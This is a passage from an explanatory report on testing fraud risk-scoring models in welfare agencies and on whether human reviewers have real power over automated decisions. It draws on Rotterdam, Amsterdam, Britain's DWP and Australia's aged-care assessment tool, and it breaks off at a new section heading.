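Until someone runs such a test, the case for STPA in a benefit agency depends on its record in other industries and on how well it explains known failures. This evidence justifies a limited effort. Enbergs found that analysing such a large system produced more remedies than anyone could develop properly, and recommended focusing on a specific part. An agency with a few weeks to spare could begin with the one control action that can leave a family without money.

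## Testing models that select people for investigation

The hypothetical Childcare Payments Agency's risk-scoring model needs testing before launch and throughout its use. Testing begins with simple arithmetic that agencies often leave out.

### How many flags are right

Suppose that 2% of the agency's 100,000 households commit fraud, and that the model flags 60% of them and 5% of the rest. It therefore flags 1,200 of the 2,000 guilty households and 4,900 of the 98,000 innocent ones, so only about one flag in five is right. The 4,900 innocent households it flags are *false positives*.

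Statisticians call the 2% the *base rate*. If it changes, the chance that a flag is correct changes too, even if the model works as before.

| Households committing fraud | Guilty households flagged | Innocent households flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 300 | 4,975 | 6% |
| 2% | 1,200 | 4,900 | 20% |
| 5% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 39% |

A supplier could make the same model sound much better by reporting that, at a base rate of 2%, it classifies 94% of households correctly. A program that never flagged anyone would classify about 98% correctly. The supplier could also say that the model is ten times as good as chance, since 6,100 random checks would find about 122 guilty households, while checking the households it flags would find 1,200. That improvement is real, but four in five of the flagged households are still innocent.

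The agency can flag fewer people by requiring a higher score. If the model then caught 40% of the guilty and wrongly flagged 1% of the innocent, 800 of its 1,780 flags (45%) would be correct, but 400 more frauds would go undetected. Someone other than the programmer should decide how many innocent families the agency may investigate for each fraud it finds.

The calculation above requires the share of claims that are fraudulent, but a published fraud rate may instead be a share of money. In an answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) put benefit fraud at 2.2% without saying which it meant. The two figures may be far apart, because a few large frauds can cost as much as many small ones.

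### What a model learns from old investigations

Developers usually train such a model on past investigations, labelled by outcome, but officials seldom chose those cases at random. In Rotterdam, according to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, they followed anonymous tips and ran themed investigations of particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the city's training data were labelled for some "illegality", compared with about 21% of those the city investigated at random.

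Scores learned from such a file are too high for the general population, so a cut-off that looks sensible on the file will flag too many people. The file can also leave out whole groups. Rotterdam's file contained 52 people under 27, where a representative one would have had about 880, yet age was the model's most influential variable.

The way officials chose cases can create a false pattern in the data. Suppose 40% of tips and 10% of themed investigations uncover an offence. If the files on women come from tips and those on men from themed investigations, women will appear four times as likely to offend, even if both sexes behave identically.

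The labels are also flawed. Rotterdam's "yes fraud" label covered both accidental and deliberate breaches of the rules. If 300 of 1,000 old investigations ended with that label and 260 of those were honest mistakes, a model trained on them would mostly learn to find people who make honest mistakes. An agency could use the model to offer those people help, but it would be poor at choosing whom to investigate for fraud.

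Labels can also pass on officials' mistakes to a model, as the Dutch monitoring list could have done. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam warns in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) that if caseworkers were wrong more often about one ethnic group, a model could learn that the group cheats more. Before training a model, an agency could ask two officials to label a few hundred old files independently, with separate labels for fraud, mistakes and unproven suspicions. If they often disagree, the labels are too unreliable to train or test a model.

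### Checking some people at random

To learn the true base rate, an agency has to check some households that neither a model nor an official picked. It could draw 1,000 households at random from all its claims, mix them with the flagged ones so that staff can't tell the two groups apart, and have staff check them all in the same way. If the fraud rate were 2%, the agency would expect to find about 20 households committing fraud in the random sample, though the number could range from 12 to 29 by chance. The model would not have flagged about eight of those 20, and their fraud would otherwise have gone undetected.

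Such a sample is large enough to tell a 2% base rate from a 5% one, but much too small to compare nationalities. It also gives the agency cleaner data for the next round of training, which helps break the feedback loops that keep investigators returning to the same people. For this reason, *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues, 2023), an independent committee's advice on Rotterdam's model, recommends combining algorithmic selection with random samples and expert-written profiles.

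The drawback is that 980 of the 1,000 households undergo a check they did nothing to prompt. That seems fair if the check is a short request for documents and payments continue, but it is much harder to defend if an investigator visits their home.

The DWP runs a random control sample alongside its model for Universal Credit advances, which are repayable sums for people awaiting their first benefit payment. Officials receive a mixture of high-risk and control cases and do not know that the model sent them, according to the DWP's transparency record *Universal Credit Advances Model* (December 2025). The DWP's earlier fairness assessment, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), found the model 2.9 times as effective as the random sample at identifying fraudulent requests.

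According to the assessment, the sample combined high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". This cannot mean half of each, unless the results were later weighted, because the fraud rate among high-risk requests could then be at most twice the sample's. Presumably the department took the same fraction of each group, so that the sample resembled all requests. More importantly, the assessment gives the ratio without the rates behind it. The model's referrals would have been right about 6% of the time if 2% of the sample was fraudulent, and 58% of the time if 20% was.

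### How a postcode stands in for a passport

A *proxy* is a variable that carries information about another one. Suppose a model never uses nationality but flags 10% of claimants in a northern district and 2% in a southern one. Each district has 1,000 claimants, of whom 600 in the north and 100 in the south are foreign nationals. The model flags 62 of the 700 foreign nationals (8.9%) and 58 of the 1,300 citizens (4.5%). Foreign nationals are about twice as likely to face a check because district is a proxy for nationality.

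Changing only the nationality on each file and rerunning the model would not change the results, because the model does not use that field. This swap test detects only direct use of a characteristic. To find proxies, an auditor has to compare how often the model flags real people in each group, or measure how well the other inputs predict nationality.

Language is a particularly strong proxy for origin. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has found that using language to select people as high-risk is indirect discrimination by origin. The committee advising on Rotterdam also rejected the use of low literacy, postcode, gender, number of children, visits to a psychologist, and officials' impressions of a person's assertiveness. It accepted missed appointments, reminders to send in information, and age. Accepting age is debatable because, unlike missing appointments, it is outside a person's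 control.

### Three meanings of "fair"

A tester also needs to decide which difference between groups counts as unfair. Suppose the agency compares 1,000 parents under 30 with 1,000 older parents. In each group, the model catches 60% of the serious errors and wrongly flags 10% of the parents who made none.

| | Parents under 30 | Older parents |
|---|---|---|
| Made a serious error | 200 | 50 |
| Rightly flagged | 120 | 30 |
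| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Statistical parity: share of the group flagged | 20% | 12.5% |
| False positive rate: share of those without an error who are flagged | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate: share of flags that are wrong | 40% | 76% |

The model is fair when judged by its false positive rate, because parents who made no errors run the same risk of being flagged at any age. Younger parents could still object that it flags them more often, and older parents that most of those it flags in their group made no errors.

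Raising the cut-off for older parents could bring their false discovery rate down to 40%. The model might then flag 40 of them, 24 rightly and 16 wrongly. But it would wrongly flag only 1.7% of careful older parents, compared with 10% of careful younger ones. The agency would also be openly applying a different standard to each age group.

The conflict arises because base rates differ between groups. If *p* is the share of a group with errors, *c* the share of those the model catches, and *f* the share of the others it wrongly flags, the false discovery rate is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *cp*]. When two groups have the same *c* and *f* but different *p*, their false discovery rates must differ too. An agency can narrow several gaps at once with better data, but it cannot close them all while the base rates differ and the model makes mistakes.

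### Taking Rotterdam's model apart

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 of those with the highest scores. The model, which the consultancy Accenture helped build, used 315 variables, including caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before.

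Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the code and the finished model. The city refused to release the training data, but the code behind the charts it sent instead turned out to contain real records without names. The journalists could therefore run the model themselves.

They tested it in two ways. First they scored the real records and compared groups. Then they copied the records and changed one characteristic for everybody, so that the same people appeared once as men and once as women. They counted a person as flagged if the score fell in the top 10%, and repeated the tests on artificial records to check whether the results held.

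The results for parents show why the journalists needed both tests. In the real records, parents appeared among the people flagged about 1.7 times as often as their numbers would suggest. When the journalists changed every record to that of a parent with one child, the figure was only 1.09, so most of the difference came from other things that parents tend to have in common. The direct effect of gender was clearer, as the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag the women as it was to flag the same people when they were recorded as men.

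Changing all the language variables together had a larger effect. People with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be above the threshold as people with good Dutch. When the journalists combined characteristics, they found that the model flagged a migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man.

The model was also not very good at selecting people to investigate. The city's own evaluation found it 50% better than random selection. If random checks found something wrong in 21% of cases, the model's selections would have been right about 31% of the time, even counting honest mistakes as successes, so most of the people it selected would have done nothing wrong. The AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, who reviewed its performance curve, called it "essentially random guessing", which is a little harsh given that it beat chance by half.

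The journalists had no record of how each investigation had ended, so the fivefold figure shows that the model flagged some people for investigation more often, but not whether it was more often wrong about them. Some of the altered profiles also described unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a small child. Neither limit affects the finding that poor Dutch language skills raised a person's score.

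Rotterdam's programmers had written a script to check for overrepresented groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it on this model. The city paused the model in 2021, before the journalists obtained it. According to a story published by the Pulitzer Center, outside auditors had found that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had also found bias and that it had changed the variables four times before pausing the model. The city accepted the findings and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, though it added that some Dutch-born residents also read poorly.

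### Amsterdam tries to build a fair one

Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 and took nearly all the steps that Rotterdam had omitted. Caseworkers screen each welfare application and send doubtful ones to investigators. The city wanted software to take over the screening so that investigators would examine fewer people and find more errors. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

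The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. They used 15 variables, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, gender and age. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They tested fairness using the *false positive share*, the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by everyone in that group, because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

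A council representing benefit recipients opposed the whole plan. It persuaded the city to drop age and some other variables, then stopped participating. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment was disproportionate and should end, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city next tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications to see which merited investigation, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports later obtained summary figures from the city for several stages of the work. The figures for the first version of the model show how the definitions conflict when applied to real people.

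| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures and Dutch applicants on the last, since its flags against Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The figures imply that officials had judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch. If officials had been too suspicious of non-Dutch applicants, the model's flags against those applicants would have looked more accurate than they were.

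The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city had also tested its caseworkers, which agencies rarely do, and found that they had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whom officials had found worth investigating and more to those whom officials had cleared, and did the reverse for Western applicants. On the city's chosen measure, the gap almost disappeared. However, the gap in false discovery rates grew, and so did the excess of wrong flags against full-time parents, a bias the city had not looked for.

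In 2023 it ran a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were also more likely to be wrongly flagged than foreigners.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low. This is consistent with the training data, in which more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had normally flagged about 7% of people. A higher cut-off could have corrected the excess of investigations. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 98 men and 120 women, it would have wrongly flagged 22% more women than men. Differences that large arise fairly often between groups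 with the same underlying error rate.

The model also completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, according to Lighthouse Reports, so the city could no longer compare the two for bias. The city could have randomly assigned half of the applications to caseworkers and the rest to the model. That would have shown whether the applicants had changed or the model had failed.

The alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted to test it for perhaps another year. Loek Berkers, one of the developers, pointed out that the city had gone back to a process that had its own biases, which nobody was correcting.

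Both had a point, but the test worked. The city had decided beforehand what the model must achieve, saw that it had not, and stopped before using it on everyone. The city has been less careful about the public record. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, was last changed in September 2025. It lists the model as out of use but still says that the model treats groups more equally and selects applications better than staff do.

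### Britain's figures for Universal Credit

The DWP has used its advances model since May 2022. Its published fairness results for April 2024 to March 2025 compare how often the model referred people in each group and how often an official then refused the advance. The department counts a referral as correct if the advance is refused.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
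|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 times | 0.55 times |

The department considers it a good sign when the two columns move together, because this suggests that the model refers a group more often when more of its requests are fraudulent. The department also argues that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so false requests may resemble genuine ones from a particular group. This could explain much of the gap for non-UK nationals, since an accurate model will refer more foreign names if criminals invent foreign identities.

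Genuine foreign applicants are still more likely to be wrongly referred. If referrals of both groups are about equally likely to be correct, and the model refers one group 2.27 times as often, a member of that group is at least 2.27 times as likely to be wrongly referred. Amsterdam considered a 30% gap on the same measure a serious problem. The British model does badly by either standard for people aged 55 to 65, because it refers them more often and those referrals are less often correct.

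The department conceded that the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups, and promised to retrain it. It nonetheless found "minimal concerns of discrimination", citing its safeguards. An official makes every decision, and approved advances are typically delayed by one day. That figure excludes people whom an official wrongly refused. Their cases count as successes for the model, and because the department trains the model on past outcomes, they may also influence its next version.

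This can happen even when nationality is not an input. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which protects the rights of European citizens in Britain, looked into the matter in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). The authority took no further action after the department assured it that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. That assurance rules out direct use of nationality, but the gap of 2.27 is what one would expect if other inputs were acting as proxies for it.

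The department could not test for race, sex or disability, because too few of the people referred had answered its equality questions. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports that Amnesty International told parliament the department may have created systems "untestable for discrimination". To check for racial bias, an agency needs to know people's race, which some claimants will understandably not want to disclose. A voluntary survey of a random sample, with the answers kept apart from the case files, might get round this problem.

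The model's direct savings have been modest. In a letter to parliament, the DWP put them at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. It added that its wider controls had prevented much more fraud indirectly. It did not tell Trendall whether the model had saved more than it cost.

In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and how the results differed between protected groups. The department replied that it did not use the models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose Universal Credit claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. Britain has at least published some results,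 whereas France's family benefits agency, CNAF, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

### A good selection can feed a bad process

Even if the Childcare Payments Agency's model passes every test its managers set, it still flags 4,900 innocent households. If one in ten of them misses the 21-day deadline and the software stops their payments, as the agency originally planned, 490 families lose €500 that month. A fair model only spreads these losses evenly across nationalities. The agency could spare all 490 families by continuing to pay until a caseworker has evidence, whereas halving the false positives would spare 245.

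Even a correct flag can lead to harm that error rates don't measure. A Dutch parent who was €100 short had made a real error, so a tester would count that flag as a success, regardless of how the all-or-nothing rule affected the parent. In Rotterdam, some flagged people only had to send in bank statements, while others had investigators go through their laundry, and small mistakes could end a person's benefit.

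El Aazani and colleagues therefore make their requirements depend on what happens after selection. The committee allows more kinds of profiling when officials use a check to help people correct their claims than when officials treat those people as suspects. It also insists that a friendlier letter is not enough, and that officials should treat a mistake first as a failure of the system. A city may not be free to treat mistakes that way. Amsterdam's spokesperson said after the pilot that the national welfare system "obliges municipalities to punish", and even a fairer Smart Check would have sent people into that system.

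## Giving human experts real power over decisions

If the Childcare Payments Agency keeps paying until a caseworker has evidence against a claim, the caseworker becomes the main protection for the 4,900 innocent households that the model flags. Many laws similarly require a person to oversee automated decisions with serious effects. This protection works only if the caseworker notices when a flag is wrong and has an *override*, the legal and practical power to replace the system's result.

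### How people use a machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other information should cast doubt on it. In an early experiment, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event that the instruments plainly showed, students who had the aid missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without it.

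That laboratory result is old, but experts behave in much the same way. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), concluded that neither expertise nor simple practice eliminates complacency or bias.

*Selective adherence* means following a machine's advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it doesn't. If a caseworker accepted a high risk score for a migrant parent but looked for an innocent explanation when a Dutch-born parent got the same score, the resulting decisions would be unfair even if the model was fair.

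Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for both tendencies in three Dutch experiments, published as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. Participants decided on teachers' contracts after reading a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, they followed the algorithm no more than the expert. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result, but participants followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

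The third experiment involved 1,345 civil servants and found neither tendency. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, though it leaves open how long the alertness lasts. The studies' comparison of algorithms with human experts also limits what they can show about automation bias, since people who defer equally to both may still be deferring too much. Survey participants also don't face the time pressure of a real caseload.

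In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission asked 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

*LLMs in Social Services* (Jennah Gosciak and colleagues, 2026) tested how a chatbot's suggestions, which varied in accuracy, affected caseworkers' answers. Caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles answered difficult questions about eligibility for food assistance and got 49% right without help. The best chatbots, which were over 96% accurate, raised that score by 27 percentage points, so the caseworkers still rejected many correct suggestions. On easy questions, however, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds. This overreliance is hard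 to fix by telling caseworkers to be more sceptical, because they already reject too many correct suggestions.

A language model can also affect what a caseworker knows about a case. Sam Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models in Long-Term Care*, took the care records of 617 people, switched the gender in each, and had several models summarise both versions. Summaries by Google's Gemma described men's needs in more serious terms than women's, while those by Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. Both models are now dated, but a caseworker who reads only a summary still cannot tell what it leaves out.

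### Two objections to human oversight

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies. Some ban fully automated decisions, and others require officials to keep their discretion or have "meaningful" input. Green argues that all of them assume people can catch an algorithm's mistakes, but the evidence suggests people mostly can't, so the policies offer little protection. They also do harm, because a government can defend a faulty system by pointing to the official who signs off its results.

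Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to adopt a system would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and a democratic body would have to approve it.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that after an accident, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the reputation of a technological system, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside. One of her cases is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors. Much of the blame went to the pilots, who had to take over in a confusing emergency even though they seldom flew by hand at that altitude.

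There is some good evidence against Green's pessimism. A technical fault caused the Allegheny child protection tool to display wrong risk scores for a time. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that call workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score on their screen was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers had information besides the score, including the caller's account of the family. The study doesn't show that they caught most of the errors, but they clearly didn't follow the tool automatically.

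An agency with weak oversight would not necessarily do better with none. Michigan's fraud findings held up better when investigators had taken part. Differences between the cases may explain some of that, but removing the investigators would still have made little sense as a remedy. Green's argument is strongest against a government that treats the presence of an official as proof of safety, and the demand for evidence beforehand seems right.

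Elish's warning fits the benefit scandals less well than it fits aviation. The Dutch cabinet resigned, and the Robodebt inquiry criticised senior officials and ministers rather than the staff who answered the phones. Somebody also has to be responsible for a decision. It is unfair to hold people responsible for something they couldn't change, but a caseworker who had the evidence, time and power to correct a mistake can fairly share the blame for leaving it.

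### Five conditions, and how to check them

An agency can turn these arguments into conditions that a reviewer's job must meet. Each condition can be checked without relying on the agency's description of its own procedures.

| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The original records and the reasons for the flag | Ask reviewers to explain why the software picked 20 recent cases |
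| Competence | Knowledge of the law, of claimants' lives and of the software's usual mistakes | Mix files with known errors into the queue and count how many reviewers catch |
| Time | Long enough to read the file and contact the household | Compare the minutes spent per case with those a careful review took in a trial |
| Authority | Legal power, and software that carries out the decision | Override a test case and follow it until the correct payment goes out |
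| Freedom from penalty | No loss of pay, rating or contract for disagreeing | Compare the appraisals and workload of staff who override often with those who rarely do |

Dutch officials could not properly review high-scoring childcare claims because they could not see which indicators had produced the score. Explaining a score isn't always enough, however. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that people relied less on wrong advice if the software made them think first, for instance by asking for their own answer before showing its suggestion. This worked better than explaining the advice, although participants liked it less. The agency could hide the score until the caseworker has recorded a provisional view.

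Australia gave officials authority that existed only on paper. Job seekers there must complete certain activities to keep their benefits. According to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*, a 2022 law gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a payment, but nobody updated the largely automated system to match, and it went on stopping payments incorrectly for more than two years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* counts 45 job seekers whose payments the system automatically cancelled under the relevant provision. Running a test case through the system would have shown that officials had no chance to use their discretion, which reading the law alone would not have revealed.

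Penalties for rejecting a flag can be subtle. If accepting a flag takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, a busy caseworker will learn to accept flags. The agency can remove that incentive by asking for a short reason for either decision.

### Three posts or a third of one

Giving caseworkers enough time is the most expensive condition to meet. The agency's model flags 6,100 households, of which 4,900 are innocent. If a caseworker spends 45 minutes on each flagged household, one round of reviews takes 4,575 hours. A full-time caseworker works about 1,500 hours a year after holidays, sickness and training, so the reviews require roughly three full-time posts. At five minutes per household, they take about 508 hours, or a third of one post.

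If careful reviewers find every wrong flag but hurried ones miss half, hurrying leaves 2,450 innocent households flagged. At €60,000 a year per post, it saves the agency about €163,000, or €66 for each of those households, while one wrongly stopped payment costs a family €500.

These figures are for one round. The agency originally planned to score claims every month, and if it flagged 6,100 households each time, careful review would need about 37 people. An agency that can afford only three reviewers should flag fewer households, for example by raising the cut-off score. It should set the number of flags and the number of reviewers together, before the software goes live. Otherwise the time reviewers spend on each family will depend on how many cases are waiting.

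Managers can detect hurried review from the share of flags that reviewers uphold. About 20% of the flags are correct, so careful reviewers should uphold about 20%. The hurried reviewers would uphold all 1,200 correct flags and 2,450 wrong ones, about 60% of the total. A manager who didn't know the expected figure might conclude from the 60% that the model was accurate.

### An assessor who cannot change the result

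In Australia's home care system for older people, human assessors collect the information but cannot override the algorithms' results. Since 1 November 2025, an assessor has visited or telephoned each applicant and entered the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then sets the applicant's funding level for the government's Support at Home programme, and another sets their priority in the queue.

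The government wanted a single assessment process after a royal commission on aged care recommended one in 2021. It collected 22,002 trial assessments in 2023 and used them to develop the funding algorithm. Assessors can use 11 clinically validated tests in areas such as mobility and memory. The algorithm accounts for what the person can do, how far other help already meets their needs, and "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex.

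The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the trial data for the government. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released the review under freedom of information law in *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The consultants mainly considered whether the data could support a system that ran alongside human funding decisions. They thought it prudent to run such a system for a time without letting it affect funding. Their scope did not include whether it would perform well enough to remove the human decision-maker.

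The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* (2026) reports evidence to a Senate hearing that the decision to remove assessors' power to override the tool dated from the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Yet HelloCare (2025) found that official guidance from May 2025 still let assessors adjust the tool's results. If both accounts are right, the department was still telling assessors they had this power about a year after the government had decided to remove it.

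New guidance issued on 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began, allowed assessors to override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term help, such as end-of-life care. They were not allowed to use the override to move someone between levels of ongoing home support. Officials had a prepared answer to the question of whether assessors could do so for First Nations people, and it began with "No".

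The department relied on rule 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules, which sets out the criteria for each level. Senator Paul Scarr, who sat on the committee that scrutinised the rules, objected that the rule doesn't mention overriding, and said in *Senate Speech* (2026) that the committee had seen no suggestion of a ban on overrides. The department and Scarr can both be right, because a rule that ties each level to fixed criteria leaves an assessor no choice even if it doesn't mention overrides, and members of parliament could easily have read it without noticing that effect.

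The override button stayed in the software because assessors still needed it for the permitted cases, but anyone who used it had to give a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides. If one broke the guidance, the department would raise it with the assessor's employer as part of managing the employer's contract. It promised to be "supportive and educational", but an employer with a government contract still had a good reason to discourage overrides.

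Assessors could still change the answers they entered. This is appropriate when an answer is wrong, but it also lets them get around the ban. An assessor who thinks a result is too low might describe the person as slightly frailer than they are. Officials would then not know that the assessor disagreed with the result, and the data they use to refine the algorithm would include false answers.

### Complaints and reviews

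An applicant who disagrees with the result has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports 989 such requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in the whole previous financial year. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
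| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for in the published breakdown | 65 |

Of the decisions that the department either upheld or changed on review, it changed 59%. People with a strong case are more likely to ask for a review, so this figure doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong across all assessments. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and at that rate fewer than one applicant in a hundred asked for a review. This doesn't show that the tool is usually right, because many of the others may have been too ill or tired to challenge a result, or may not have known that they could.

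Other evidence is worrying but no better at measuring the problem. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) reports that the industry body Ageing Australia had more than 150 examples of incorrect results. Ageing Australia represents care providers, who gain from higher funding, and it had no reason to collect examples of correct results. The government's decision in June to create a separate priority route for people with motor neurone disease is more telling. Liao reports that the tool had repeatedly failed to identify how urgently they needed help.

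Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, compared the system to Robodebt. The comparison is fair about staff having to issue results they can see are wrong. But Robodebt's debts had no sound legal basis, whereas the aged-care tool applies rules made under an act of parliament.

Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* points out that no studies show how well the tool's combination of 11 tests predicts the services people go on to need, so nobody can say how good the algorithm is. It also argues that each test has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines them. This criticism is weaker, because the errors might compound but can also cancel out, which is one reason for using several tests.

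### Parliament and the Ombudsman

On 2 July 2026 the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, against the government's wishes. The Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026) names its sponsors as the Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock. As Liao describes the bill, qualified assessors could change a result they judged mistaken. Each applicant's notice would have to explain the tool's part in the result, and anyone assessed since November 2025 could insist on a new assessment if they thought their result was wrong.

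The aged care minister, Sam Rae, responded on the day of the vote by promising human oversight designed by the government (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). Under this plan, an assessor could refer a difficult case to the System Governor, the head of the department, who could change the result in "extenuating circumstances". The Senate's bill then stalled in the House of Representatives, where the governing Labor party has a majority and moved to shut down debate on it (Aged Care Insite, 2026, *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies*).

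In *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), submitted to a Senate inquiry in July, the Inspector-General of Aged Care asked the government to give clinical assessors the power, by the end of the year, to override inappropriate results from the assessment tool. The Inspector-General accepted that the tool was meant to make assessments consistent, but thought it also served to ration care and limit spending.

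The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government agencies, had been investigating since April. Two months before the aged-care tool took effect, the office had already published *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), a short report prompted by one man's complaint, on why agencies must be willing to check automated decisions.

The Ombudsman reported on the aged-care tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and that assessors had no legal authority to replace a result, even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt inquiry. One called for plain-language explanations, a route to review and published algorithms,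 and the other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The official meant the mathematics, which consists of rules and regression equations. But the published rules left out the equations for the compounding factors, so outsiders could not calculate a result. The department released more information on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that experts could use it to reproduce a result.

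The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or measure how often people received a wrong one. Its case for an override is therefore based on the lack of any way to remedy an error when a decision is made, and would hold even if errors were rare.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let the officials who formally approve assessments substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. In reply, the department cited the 22,000 trial assessments and the more than 200,000 from 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department only "noted" the recommendation on overrides and pointed to its own narrower plan.

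A month later, the Senate committee examining Support at Home also recommended that clinicians be able to override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) describes the committee's report as an interim one in which it seeks immediate changes to the law.

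The government expects its review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of the funding and priority algorithms, due in the first half of that year. The January route is an improvement because it will give someone authority. But that person will work from a file in the department, while the assessor who met the applicant at home can only refer the case. A person with common problems whose funding is one level too low may also have trouble showing that their circumstances are exceptional.

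### The case against override

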